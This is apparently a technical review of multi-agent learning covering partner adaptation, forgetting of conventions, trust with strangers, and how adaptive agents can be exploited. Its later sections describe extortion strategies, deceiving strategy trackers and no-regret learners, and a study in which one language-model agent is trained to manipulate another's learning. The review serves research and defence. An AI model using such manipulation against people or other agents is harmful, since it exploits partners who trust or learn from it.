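A direct test would train one group of agents in the original pool and another in the same pool plus fixed players that sometimes switch policies. Both groups would then face the same switches, along with a third group that the experimenter tells about each switch. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) offers a possible measure, *post-switch oracle regret*, which totals how much less an agent earned in the rounds after a switch than it would have with an immediate best response to the partner's true behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, the immediate best response is always to defect, so cooperating with tit-for-tat would count as a mistake. The comparison would need a best response that takes future rounds into account.

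### In-context adaptation in cooperative tasks

*CooT* applies in-context adaptation to tasks in which all players want the same result. Its training data came from 36 partners, many with hidden preferences such as standing still or avoiding dishes, and from agents trained to respond well to each one. A transformer learned to use five past episodes with a partner to predict what the agent trained for that partner would do. It then played 50 episodes with each unfamiliar partner.

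The table gives average scores in five Overcooked kitchens. HSP trains one recurrent policy with a varied set of partners. Plain imitation copies the well-matched agents' actions without using any history.

| Kitchen | CooT | HSP | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 26.2 |
| Ring with several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 |
| Counter circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Separate workspaces | 129.5 | 134.0 | 108.8 |
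| Divided kitchen | 101.9 | 55.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 |

CooT had its clearest advantage over both in the ring with several recipes, where the players had more ways to obstruct each other. When it controlled one of three attackers in a football game, CooT averaged 2.50 goals an episode, compared with 1.97 for plain imitation, but the results varied widely.

In a study with 36 human participants, CooT scored 63.5 on average, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of them chose it as their favourite partner. Participants rated its adaptivity only slightly higher than that agent's, at 3.1 against 2.9.

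CooT adds an episode to its record only after the episode has ended. During play, it sees just a few recent states of the current episode, so it has little evidence for recognising a switch. It may also recover from swaps between episodes without recognising them. CooT took five or six episodes to recover from three of the six swaps, and after five episodes the old partner is no longer in the record. But it recovered from the other three in only one or two episodes, so it could sometimes adapt while most of its record still described the old partner.

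In the ring kitchen, CooT's average score rose from 33.9 with one past episode to 41.1 with five, then fell to 36.0 with seven. The researchers attribute the fall to outdated history, but CooT's scores in this kitchen varied by several points between training runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

A larger benchmark casts doubt on how widely this approach works. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two in-context methods, including the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on which CooT builds. They used a harder version of Overcooked in which each player sees only part of the kitchen. The agents learned from data from 80 partners trained with reinforcement learning, then played with partners that followed hand-written rules. In familiar kitchens, the two methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, while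 an agent acting at random averaged 7.4. Scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger networks helped modestly, and longer histories helped only in some settings.

In some of these kitchens, the agents had little opportunity to show that they could adapt. With the most capable partner, even the random agent scored between 35 and 40 in four of six kitchens, and no method scored above 40. With the two least capable partners, most scores were close to zero. The strongest evidence of failure comes from a kitchen where the random agent scored 0 and the two in-context methods averaged −7.9 and −15.9, so their actions did more harm than random ones.

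CooT's test partners were new, but the researchers made them in much the same way as its training partners, by giving them hidden preferences. Jing and colleagues deliberately tested their agents with a different kind of partner from those used in training. This difference may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because they report that their agents also failed with unfamiliar partners of the kind used in training. Their agents failed to adapt even though each partner stayed fixed throughout.

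## New partners and forgotten conventions

In-context agents adapt to a partner without changing their weights. The alternative, continuing to train with each new partner, is slow because fine-tuning can take thousands or millions of recorded games, according to *CooT*. It can also erase what the agent learned with earlier partners.

Suppose a robot footballer has two partners: A expects passes to the left, and B expects them to the right. The robot scores 1 for a pass to the expected side and 0 otherwise. Training with A raises its probability of passing left from 50% to 95%, and training with B then lowers it to 5%. When A returns, 95% of the robot's passes fail, although A still plays as before.

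Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, define conventions by this kind of incompatibility. Let J(π, π′) be the average return when policies π and π′ play together. Two policies share a convention if

J(π, π′) ≥ min{J(π, π), J(π′, π′)} − ε

and follow different conventions if

J(π, π′) ≤ min{J(π, π), J(π′, π′)} − δ

where δ is larger than ε. A player who always uses the left and one who always uses the right each score 1 with a copy of themselves and 0 with each other, so here the gap δ is as large as it can be.

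### Measuring what an agent forgets

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, write a(i, j) for the agent's score with partner j after training with partner i. *Forgetting* of partner j, once the agent has trained with t partners, is the best earlier score minus the current one:

f = max a(l, j) − a(t, j), over all l < t

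For the footballer and partner A, this is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier partners on later ones. Nekoei and colleagues measure it as the average score with partners the agent has yet to train with. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) instead measures learning speed, as (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀), where A is the agent's average score during training on a new task and A₀ is the average for an agent that starts from scratch. Scores in *MEAL* can exceed 1, and if A₀ does, the formula changes sign and counts faster learning as negative transfer. After training with partner A, the footballer's forward transfer to partner B is only 0.05 by Nekoei and colleagues' measure, while a beginner would score 0.50. By *MEAL*'s measure it is negative, because the footballer has to unlearn passing left and so learns B's convention later than a beginner would.

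Low forgetting is only useful if the agent can still learn, because an agent that never learns anything has nothing to forget. Researchers call this the trade-off between *stability* and *plasticity*.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Telling the agent who its partner is reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the footballer passes left to A with probability σ(u + a) and to B with probability σ(u + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight u is used with both partners, a only with A, and b only with B. All three weights start at zero, and training changes u and the current partner's weight by equal amounts.

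| Stage | u | a | b | Left with A | Left with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training with A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 95% | 82% |
| Then B, ordinary training | −0.75 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 68% | 5% |
| Then B, with u held still | 1.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 95% | 5% |

Ordinary training damages play with A because it moves the shared weight. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) makes such weights harder to move. While the agent trains with its k-th partner, it minimises

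L + (λ/2) Σₜ Σᵢ Fₜᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ₜᵢ)²

where the first sum runs over the k − 1 earlier partners and the second over all the weights.

- L is the ordinary loss with the current partner.
- θᵢ is the present value of weight i, and θ*ₜᵢ is its value when training with partner t ended. The squared difference penalises movement away from the old value.
- Fₜᵢ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly a small change in weight i would alter the agent's action probabilities with partner t.
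- λ sets how much the old partners count against the current one.

After training with A, the Fisher information is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for both u and a. It is zero for b, because b had no effect on play with A. A large λ therefore holds u nearly still and leaves b free to move, which gives roughly the last row of the table. If the agent had only the weight u for both partners, EWC would let it keep left or learn right, but not both.

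Since EWC adds a penalty for every past partner, the network's weights gradually become harder to change. *Online EWC* keeps a single running total, F⁽ᵏ⁾ = γF⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + Fₖ, and penalises movement from the most recent weights only. With γ = 0.9, as in MEAL, the first partner's Fisher values are still counted at 53% of their original size when the agent trains with its eighth partner. Tomilin and colleagues compared the two versions on sequences of different kitchens. Over 10 kitchens, EWC scored 1.60 and Online EWC scored 1.55, but over 100 kitchens, EWC fell to 0.23 while Online EWC scored 1.45.

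### Lifelong Hanabi

Nekoei and colleagues built the first benchmark for this problem around Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to build stacks of cards in order, for a score of up to 25. Play depends heavily on conventions about what hints mean. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), Shih, Sawhney and colleagues mention one group of trained agents that used a red or yellow hint to mean that the other player's newest card was playable.

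The benchmark, Lifelong Hanabi, starts with a pool of more than 100 agents, each trained by playing with itself, using one of ten combinations of learning methods and one of five network designs. Most play well with themselves, but many play badly with each other. One agent from the pool becomes the learner and trains with five others in turn, while their policies stay fixed. In the *zero-shot* test, the learner plays with a partner without further training. In the *few-shot* test, it first makes 50 learning updates with that partner.

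The table gives results for a sequence of partners with whom the learner initially scored badly. Hanabi scores are divided by 25. Adam and SGD are two standard rules for updating a network's weights. Experience replay adds stored games played with earlier partners to the training.

| Training | Zero-shot score | Zero-shot forgetting | Few-shot score | Few-shot forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Adam | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
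| Online EWC, Adam | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Plain, SGD | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Experience replay, SGD | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| All partners at once, Adam | 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| All partners at once, SGD | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

Replacing Adam with SGD reduced forgetting more than adding Online EWC did. But the SGD learners gained almost nothing from the 50 extra updates, and SGD reached only 0.50 even when the learner trained with all five partners at once. Their low forgetting therefore partly reflects how little they learned. Online EWC with Adam forgot more but ended with the best score of any sequential method and recovered some of its old conventions quickly.

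Sequential training also made the learner better with unfamiliar partners. With 20 agents from outside its training sequence, a learner using experience replay improved from 8.2 points to 16.3. Its score with a copy of itself fell from 23.9 to 20.9, so it had partly lost its original convention. Its gains with future partners rose when it began training with a new partner, then shrank as it specialised. All the partners in these tests had fixed policies. Nekoei and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, partners that also learned were extremely difficult for current methods.

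### Eight partners in the kitchen

Tomilin and colleagues ran a similar test in Overcooked, with eight fixed partners in a set order and 100 million steps of training with each. The first three came from a population trained to score well with copies of themselves and badly with one another. The fourth was a planner with simple human-like priorities, which filled the pots first and otherwise delivered soup. The last four were a partner that only handled onions, one that only handled plates, one that moved at random and one that stood still.

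The experiments used four well-known kitchens (Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit) and compared plain fine-tuning with Online EWC and Online MAS. MAS works like EWC but measures a weight's importance by how much it influences the policy's output. The score was the number of soups delivered divided by the number a perfect cook could deliver alone.

With fine-tuning, the agent forgot sharply each time its partner was replaced, and its final average score across the eight partners in Coordination Ring was close to zero. Online EWC and Online MAS retained far more there. Their scores with the earliest partners stayed near or above 1 long after training with them ended, though retention weakened over the last few partners. All three methods reached similar peak scores with each partner during training, so they learned about equally well but differed in how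 much they retained.

A score near 1 is weak evidence that the agent remembers a convention, because one good cook could reach it alone. An agent trained with a partner who stands still has to learn to cook alone, and this skill would help it do well with many other partners. The fixed order also makes it impossible to separate the effect of a partner's type from the effect of its place in the sequence.

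Soup counts can hide other changes as well. In their experiments with changing kitchens, Tomilin and colleagues measured how differently two teammates behaved, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their actions. In the easiest kitchens, Online EWC's forgetting score was 0.06 for soup but 0.28 for this divergence, so the agents kept delivering soup while their division of labour weakened. This measure would not detect the footballer's problem, because two teammates who swap roles, or who both change from left to right, may differ from each other as much as before.

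The partner experiment also compared a single output layer with separate *output heads*, one for each partner, on top of shared layers. In the earlier kitchen experiments, removing separate heads had cut scores to about a third. With changing partners, separate heads helped Online EWC and Online MAS, most clearly in the harder kitchens, but did not help fine-tuning. Tomilin and colleagues explain that fine-tuning rewrites the shared layers, so an old head no longer receives the features it learned to use. In the footballer example, play with A got worse because u changed, even though the weight a stayed the same.

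To use the right head, the agent has to know which partner it has. Tomilin and colleagues gave it this information in both training and testing, so their results measure only its memory. Outside the laboratory, the agent would need to identify its partner itself, as an agent with a library of responses to known strategies does.

### Trusting a stranger

A new partner in Hanabi or Overcooked may follow an incompatible convention but gains nothing by exploiting the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent also has to decide how much to trust a partner it knows nothing about, and it may be able to replace a bad one.

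In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) simulated 20 Q-learners with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either player could end the partnership, in which case both got random new partners whose past behaviour they could not see. Each agent learned one policy for the first round with a partner and another for later rounds. The later policy could depend on the partner's last action.

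The agents soon learned to defect against strangers. Most then stayed with their partner anyway. Over millions of episodes, they learned to cooperate from the second round on and to leave partners who defected. Mutual cooperation stabilised at about 75% of outcomes. When the researchers assigned partners at random every round, the agents learned to defect.

Russell and colleagues compare the opening defection to a period of hazing, which lowers the payoff from leaving and starting again. With these payoffs, one round of hazing is not quite enough to make exploiting new partners worse than cooperating. An agent that defects in both rounds with a new partner and then leaves earns 1 and then 5 if the partner cooperates in the second round, which averages 3 a round, the same as lasting cooperation. But if only a fraction q of the available strangers would cooperate in the second round, the average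 is 1 + 2q. Cooperators tend to stay together, so the agents looking for partners are mostly defectors, q is low, and exploiting one stranger after another yields a low average payoff.

The opening defection also creates a problem for tit-for-tat, because two such players who defect when they meet will keep copying each other's defection until one cooperates by chance or leaves. Agents that always cooperated after the first round, and left if the partner kept defecting, avoided this problem. When Russell and colleagues let agents learn a third policy, for the third round onwards, most defected for two rounds instead of one. Two rounds of hazing are a stronger deterrent, since exploiting willing strangers then averages only 7/3 a round, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. The researchers attribute the low rate to the harder learning problem.

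In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, the same researchers (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) mathematically analyze a simpler case, a large population in which each agent cooperates with some probability, regardless of what its partner has done. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by c and raises its partner's by b. A fixed rule determines which pairs stay together, and agents adjust their probabilities by policy gradient. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population ends up defecting.

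Now suppose pairs stay together only if both cooperated. Half the population cooperates 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner in half of all cases, and the partners it keeps cooperate 82% of the time on average. Otherwise it draws a new partner, who cooperates 50% of the time. Overall, its next partner cooperates with probability 0.66. An agent that defects always draws a new partner, for a probability of 0.50. The difference, 0.16, is exactly the variance of cooperation rates in the population. In a game of two rounds, cooperation therefore rises on average if

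b × variance > 2c

where 2c is the cost of cooperating in both rounds. If everyone cooperates at the same rate, the variance is zero and there is no better partner to keep. Surprisingly, the opposite rule, under which pairs stay together only if both defected, leads to the same condition, because it traps defectors with each other.

Cooperation rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4 and the condition requires b > 8c. (The paper gives b > 4c, which does not follow from its formula.) Longer games relax this requirement.

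Chance can supply the missing variance. In the main simulations, b was 3 and c was 0.1, so cooperation needed a variance above 0.067. The starting population had a variance of only 0.05, yet a cluster of cooperators still formed alongside a cluster of defectors. Random outcomes during learning had presumably increased the variance. Another simulation supports this explanation: when every agent started at 50% cooperation, a higher learning rate spread the population out and allowed a cooperative cluster to form.

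### One convention or several

Whether an agent should learn each partner's convention depends on how long partners stay and how good the alternative is. Suppose the footballer can also make a slow pass to its partner's feet, which is worth 0.8 with any partner. If an unknown partner is equally likely to expect left or right, the footballer can instead guess the side on the first pass and be right from then on. Over n passes, this scores n − 0.5 on average, compared with 0.8n for the slow pass, so adapting is better if the partner stays for at least three passes. If a new partner may take over unannounced before each pass with probability s, an agent that relies on the last pass succeeds with probability 1 − s/2. The slow pass is better once s exceeds 0.4.

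Sometimes every option is arbitrary. If the only options are left and right, an agent that avoids arbitrary choices can only pick at random and will fail half the time. Nekoei and colleagues point out that *Other-Play*, a training method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, also has to know the game's symmetries in advance. Sriraman and colleagues add that people often follow social norms, so an agent working with them can't avoid conventions altogether.

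An agent that stores a convention under each partner's name has to recognise the partner, and it will use the wrong convention if that partner has since changed. An agent that stores conventions without names can use the same one with many partners and notice when a partner changes, but it needs to see behaviour that distinguishes the conventions. The Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma needed less information, because their policies for strangers and established partners depended only on how long the partnership had lasted and what the partner had just done.

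Shih and colleagues' network has one task module shared across partners and a separate module for each partner's conventions. The network is given the current partner's identity and multiplies the action probabilities from the task module by those from that partner's module. Training pushes the task module towards the average of the best responses to all partners. For the footballer, the task module would give left and right equal probability and rule out kicking the ball off the pitch, and the partner module would determine the side. The network adapted to new partners faster than networks without separate modules. However, its task module kept changing while it learned to play with a new partner, and the researchers did not test whether it could still play the old task with earlier partners.

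People seem to make a similar division. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs repeatedly choose among four options. A pair scored only if both partners picked the same good option. When the task changed, pairs coordinated better on the first try in cases where the same two options were still good than in cases where the good options were new.

When a partner knows several conventions, an agent that only adapts may settle for a poor one. Sriraman and colleagues trained an agent both with partners that stuck to one convention and with followers that could adapt to some conventions but not others. It learned to try the most valuable convention first and to give way if the partner did not follow. In a matching game whose conventions had different values, it achieved 75% of the best possible return with adaptive partners, compared with 65% for an agent trained only to adapt. With a copy of itself,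 it achieved only 60%, compared with 71% for the other agent. It had not trained with partners that, like itself, tried to steer the other player and gave way only if that failed.

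## How adaptation can be exploited

An agent that adapts to its partner also gives the partner a way to influence it:

1. An adaptive agent changes its play in response to evidence about its partner.
2. The partner's own actions provide that evidence.
3. The partner can therefore choose its actions for their effect on the agent.

To profit from this, the partner must also know roughly how the agent responds and gain more from the response than it gives up to cause it.

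Adaptation can't always be exploited. Some agents have one action that is best whatever the partner does, so no evidence changes their play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a *deception bonus* as the extra payoff a player gets from a well-planned sequence of actions, compared with the best fixed strategy it could announce in advance. The bonus is zero against a learner with one dominant action. A partner may also have little influence because it supplies only a small part of the agent's evidence. An agent that pools its experience of 100 partners barely reacts to any one of them, though it also adapts badly to each.

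The partner may also not know enough to exploit the learner fully. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which a player facing certain common learning algorithms needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to find the best strategy to commit to. Even a player who knows the learner's rule may be unable to compute the best deception. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the best deception is NP-hard (so nobody knows an efficient method for all games) when the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. But an exploiter needs only a profitable plan, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma four numbers are enough to specify one.

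### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player, X, tie her average payoff to that of her partner, Y. Let v be the long-run share of rounds with each outcome, with X's action first, and let p₁ to p₄ be X's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. In a long game, X's cooperation rate is the same whether we count from this round or the next, so

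(p₁ − 1)v(CC) + (p₂ − 1)v(CD) + p₃v(DC) + p₄v(DD) = 0

This holds whatever Y does. X can therefore choose any combination of payoffs she wants to average zero and make the four coefficients proportional to it. Press and Dyson call these strategies *zero-determinant* because they derive the result from a determinant that equals zero. Suppose X wants her average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times Y's. She then needs (X's payoff − 1) − 3(Y's payoff − 1) to average zero.

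| Previous round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | (X − 1) − 3(Y − 1) | Coefficient, after dividing by 26 | X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | 0 | 5 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of at least 13 keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. If Y always cooperates, the share x of rounds in which X cooperates satisfies x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x), so x is 7/11. X then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or 1.91. These averages match the published figures. X gains 2.73 over mutual defection, three times Y's gain of 0.91.

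Under this rule, Y receives a quarter of any increase in the pair's total payoff and X receives the rest. Y can only raise his own payoff by raising the total, which means cooperating more. If Y never cooperates, both players average 1. If he cooperates at random in half of the rounds, he averages 1.52 and X averages 2.56. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and X averages 3.73. A partner that keeps making small changes that raise its own payoff will therefore drift towards full cooperation.

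Press and Dyson have no general proof that an adapting partner always reaches full cooperation, but in their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, it did so every time. If mutual defection paid more than 2.5 instead of 1, a partner that always defected would lose by starting to cooperate, so it would keep defecting.

Related strategies let X set Y's average payoff to any value between 1 and 3, whatever Y does. By switching slowly among them, X could reward Y for any behaviour X wanted.

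### Extortion against people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data. Two of the programs were extortionate, and the stronger one used the factor of 3 derived above. The other two were generous. Like the extortionate ones, they reward cooperation, but they let the partner earn at least as much as they do.

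Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played. But the strong extorter averaged only 19.2 cents a round, about half of the 37.3 it would have earned from a fully cooperative partner. The strongly generous program averaged 23.7. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extorters and 67.7% with the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated. When a student cooperated ten percentage points less often, the strong extorter lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1.

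Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, motivated partly by fairness. But a simpler habit of copying the program's last move could explain most of it, and many students may have resisted extortion without recognising it. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. A player who cooperated at those rates against all four programs would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extorters and 63% with the generous programs. The extorters never cooperate after mutual defection, so reciprocating players get stuck there.

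Later experiments found conditions in which people give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), the games were longer and participants knew they faced a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous programs, and extortion earned more. Giving in is sensible against a fixed program, because refusing will not change how it plays. Having power over a partner also helps extortion succeed. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could have their partner replaced. Those who extorted averaged 27.1 cents while their partners averaged 16.1, and those who did not extort averaged 22.1.

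### Steering a no-regret learner

Extortion works on a partner that compares whole strategies and discovers that its cooperation brings later rewards. Many learning algorithms only compare single actions. A *no-regret* learner is one that, over a long game, earns about as much per round as it would have by always playing the best single action against the same moves from its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation always earns less than defection would have earned in the same round, so such a learner ends up defecting, and its partner can neither extort it nor persuade it to cooperate.

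In other games it is easier to influence. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare what a player can earn against such a learner with the *Stackelberg value*. This is the player's payoff if it announces the mixture of actions that serves it best and the learner plays its best response. If the learner has no dominated actions, the player can average arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret algorithm. In the long run it cannot do better if any of these conditions holds:

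- the two payoffs always add up to the same constant
- the learner has only two actions
- the learner also has no *swap regret*, meaning that it could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it

The player can sometimes do much better against *mean-based* learners, which lack these protections and favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. These learners include widely used algorithms such as multiplicative weights and EXP3. The following version of Deng and colleagues' example lists the player's payoff first.

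| Player's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but the player can earn more by choosing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, Left would have earned the learner 50, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner has settled on Left. Left loses its lead over Right after 50 rounds of Bottom. Right then has the highest total until the end, because Middle takes all 500 rounds to catch up. The player earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

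The learner had no regret by the usual measure, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action would have earned more. But it played Right in 450 rounds in which Middle would have earned 1 more per round, so its swap regret is 450. An algorithm without swap regret would have prevented this.

The player is guaranteed an average of at least the Stackelberg value only when facing a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the player averages strictly less.

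### Misleading a strategy tracker

When an agent tracks its partner's strategy, the partner can target the agent's belief or detector. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes the basic trick, in which an opponent plays very conservatively until the agent starts to exploit that style, then turns aggressive.

The earlier agent, which assumed its partner was always either a 90% or a 10% cooperator, needs to see 20 defections to cancel the evidence from 20 cooperations. If it cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma as long as it assigns the 90% type the higher probability, a partner that alternates between 20 rounds of cooperation and 20 of defection would average 4 points a round, while the agent would average 1.5.

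Detectors have similar weaknesses. If DriftER waits for three wrong predictions in a row, a partner that repeatedly defects twice and cooperates once will never trigger it. If the agent keeps cooperating, the partner averages 4.33 per round and the agent 1. The partner gains here by switching too fast for the agent to learn, although DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that an advanced partner gains nothing by doing so.

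A cumulative score is harder to exploit. The CUSUM detector built for a drop from 90% to 60% cooperation would catch this partner in the fifth round. It would still miss a partner that defects every fifth round, because four cooperations cancel each defection. That partner averages 3.4 per round and the agent 2.4, compared with 3.2 and 2.7 when the partner is an honest 90% cooperator. The detector limits how much the partner can take, but some exploitation is still possible.

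A partner can also pretend throughout to have different interests. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who patrols one of two areas while a poacher attacks one. The ranger learns the poacher's payoffs from his behaviour, then chooses how often to patrol each area in response. A poacher of type A values area 1 highly, so the ranger would patrol it 75% of the time, leaving the poacher an average payoff of 0. If the poacher instead behaves like type B, who values both areas equally, the ranger patrols each half the time. He then attacks area 1 for an average payoff of 1, while the ranger's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

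The ranger can defend against this by committing in advance to a response for each apparent type. She keeps the patrol for type B nearly even but shifts the odds slightly so that a real type B prefers area 2. A type A poacher must now attack area 2 to pass as type B, but he would average −1/3 there, so he does better by acting as type A. The change lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005 when she faces a real type B.

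A partner that models the tracker's beliefs can predict the tracker's next reply, as Yang and colleagues' Bayes-ToMoP did. The tracker may still notice that something is wrong, even if it cannot follow the partner's reasoning. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), such an agent compares its partner's behaviour with its models' predictions and treats a mismatch as a sign that none of those models fits the partner. Like the BPR+ test for unknown strategies, this test can raise false alarms.

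### Shaping a language model

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model can exploit another's learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a very small model, and chose each action by producing a single token. The researchers trained them with PPO on blocks of five 20-round episodes. One player, the ordinary learner, saw only the last round and updated its weights after every episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a count of all outcomes so far in the block and updated only when the block ended, so its training rewarded it for the effects of its play on the learner's updates.

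The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (win 1, lose 1) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

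In Chicken, a player who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves, but both lose 5 if neither swerves. The shaper learned to go straight, and its partner learned to swerve.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its partner more than extortion could. With these payoffs, even an extreme extorter could average no more than 3.67, and its partner would get at least 1. The shaper's partner got 0.10, although it could have secured 1 by always defecting. One possible reason is that a learner that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defection, so it rarely learns that defecting would score higher. The matching pennies result also suggests that the partner learned poorly. The game is zero-sum, so by Deng and colleagues' theorem a no-regret learner would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run.

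The shaper succeeded with partners that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a count of the current episode's outcomes did not help it in the prisoner's dilemma, so extra information within an episode was not enough. However, the researchers tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and partners, which a real exploiter might not be able to do. They also tested only one model, which could not negotiate, threaten or explain itself.

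### Defences and their costs

An agent can insist on a *guaranteed minimum*, the most it can secure whatever its partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 a round, and an agent that switched to permanent defection when its average fell too far below 1 would have avoided the 0.10 result. DiGiovanni and Tewari describe an algorithm, FAL-SG, that never does much worse on average than this minimum. But the minimum doesn't protect the agent from an extorter, who leaves it 1.91 a round, which is above the minimum. Insisting on the minimum can also prevent cooperation. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the guaranteed minimum is 3, and an agent that refused to risk any of it could never hunt stag with a stranger. Each failed attempt loses 3 points, so an agent willing to lose 30 points could fail ten times.

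*Slower forgiveness* makes repeated betrayal unprofitable. Suppose that after m defections by its partner, an agent defects until the partner has cooperated K times. With the usual payoffs, the partner gains 2 from each betrayal and loses 3 in each round of making amends, so it loses overall if K is more than two thirds of m. But this rule also harms honest partners who make mistakes. A tit-for-tat partner that defects once by mistake will copy the agent's defections and never make amends, so a single error can end cooperation permanently.

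An agent can also *commit to refuse unequal terms*. Refusing to cooperate with the factor-3 extorter lowers the agent's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73. If the extorter then moves to equal terms, the agent gets 1.09 more a round than it did under extortion, so about 84 rounds of fair cooperation make up for 100 rounds of refusal. This works only if the extorter notices and can change. Press and Dyson point out that resistance is futile if the extorter has set her strategy and "gone to lunch". A partner that can replace the agent has less reason to concede, and two players who each insist on unequal terms will both end up defecting.

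The agent's designers can also change what it tries to minimise. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret*, which counts how the partner would have reacted to different play. If u_t is the agent's payoff in round t, given its actions so far, policy regret is

max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

The first sum is what the agent would have earned by playing action a from the start, given how the partner would have reacted. In the earlier example, where the partner punished early defections for the rest of the game, constant defection had no ordinary regret. But it earned 1,800 less than constant cooperation would have, so its policy regret was 1,800.

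To keep policy regret low, the agent must repeat each action long enough for the partner's reaction to show, and learn only from the average result. For a simple choice among a few actions over T rounds, this raises the guaranteed limit on regret from around √T to around T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 points instead of 1,000. The guarantee also holds only if the partner's memory is limited. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every partner with unlimited memory, because some, like GRIM, respond to a single defection by defecting forever.

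Minimising ordinary regret and minimising policy regret can require opposite behaviour. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which repeating one action yields 1/2, deviating after two identical actions yields 1, and any action yields 0 if the previous two differed. Repetition is best in the long run, but under ordinary regret it counts as a missed gain of 1/2 in every round. The paper also proves that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that react only slightly to recent actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners would both defect and have no policy regret, because neither would respond enough to the other's cooperation to reward it.

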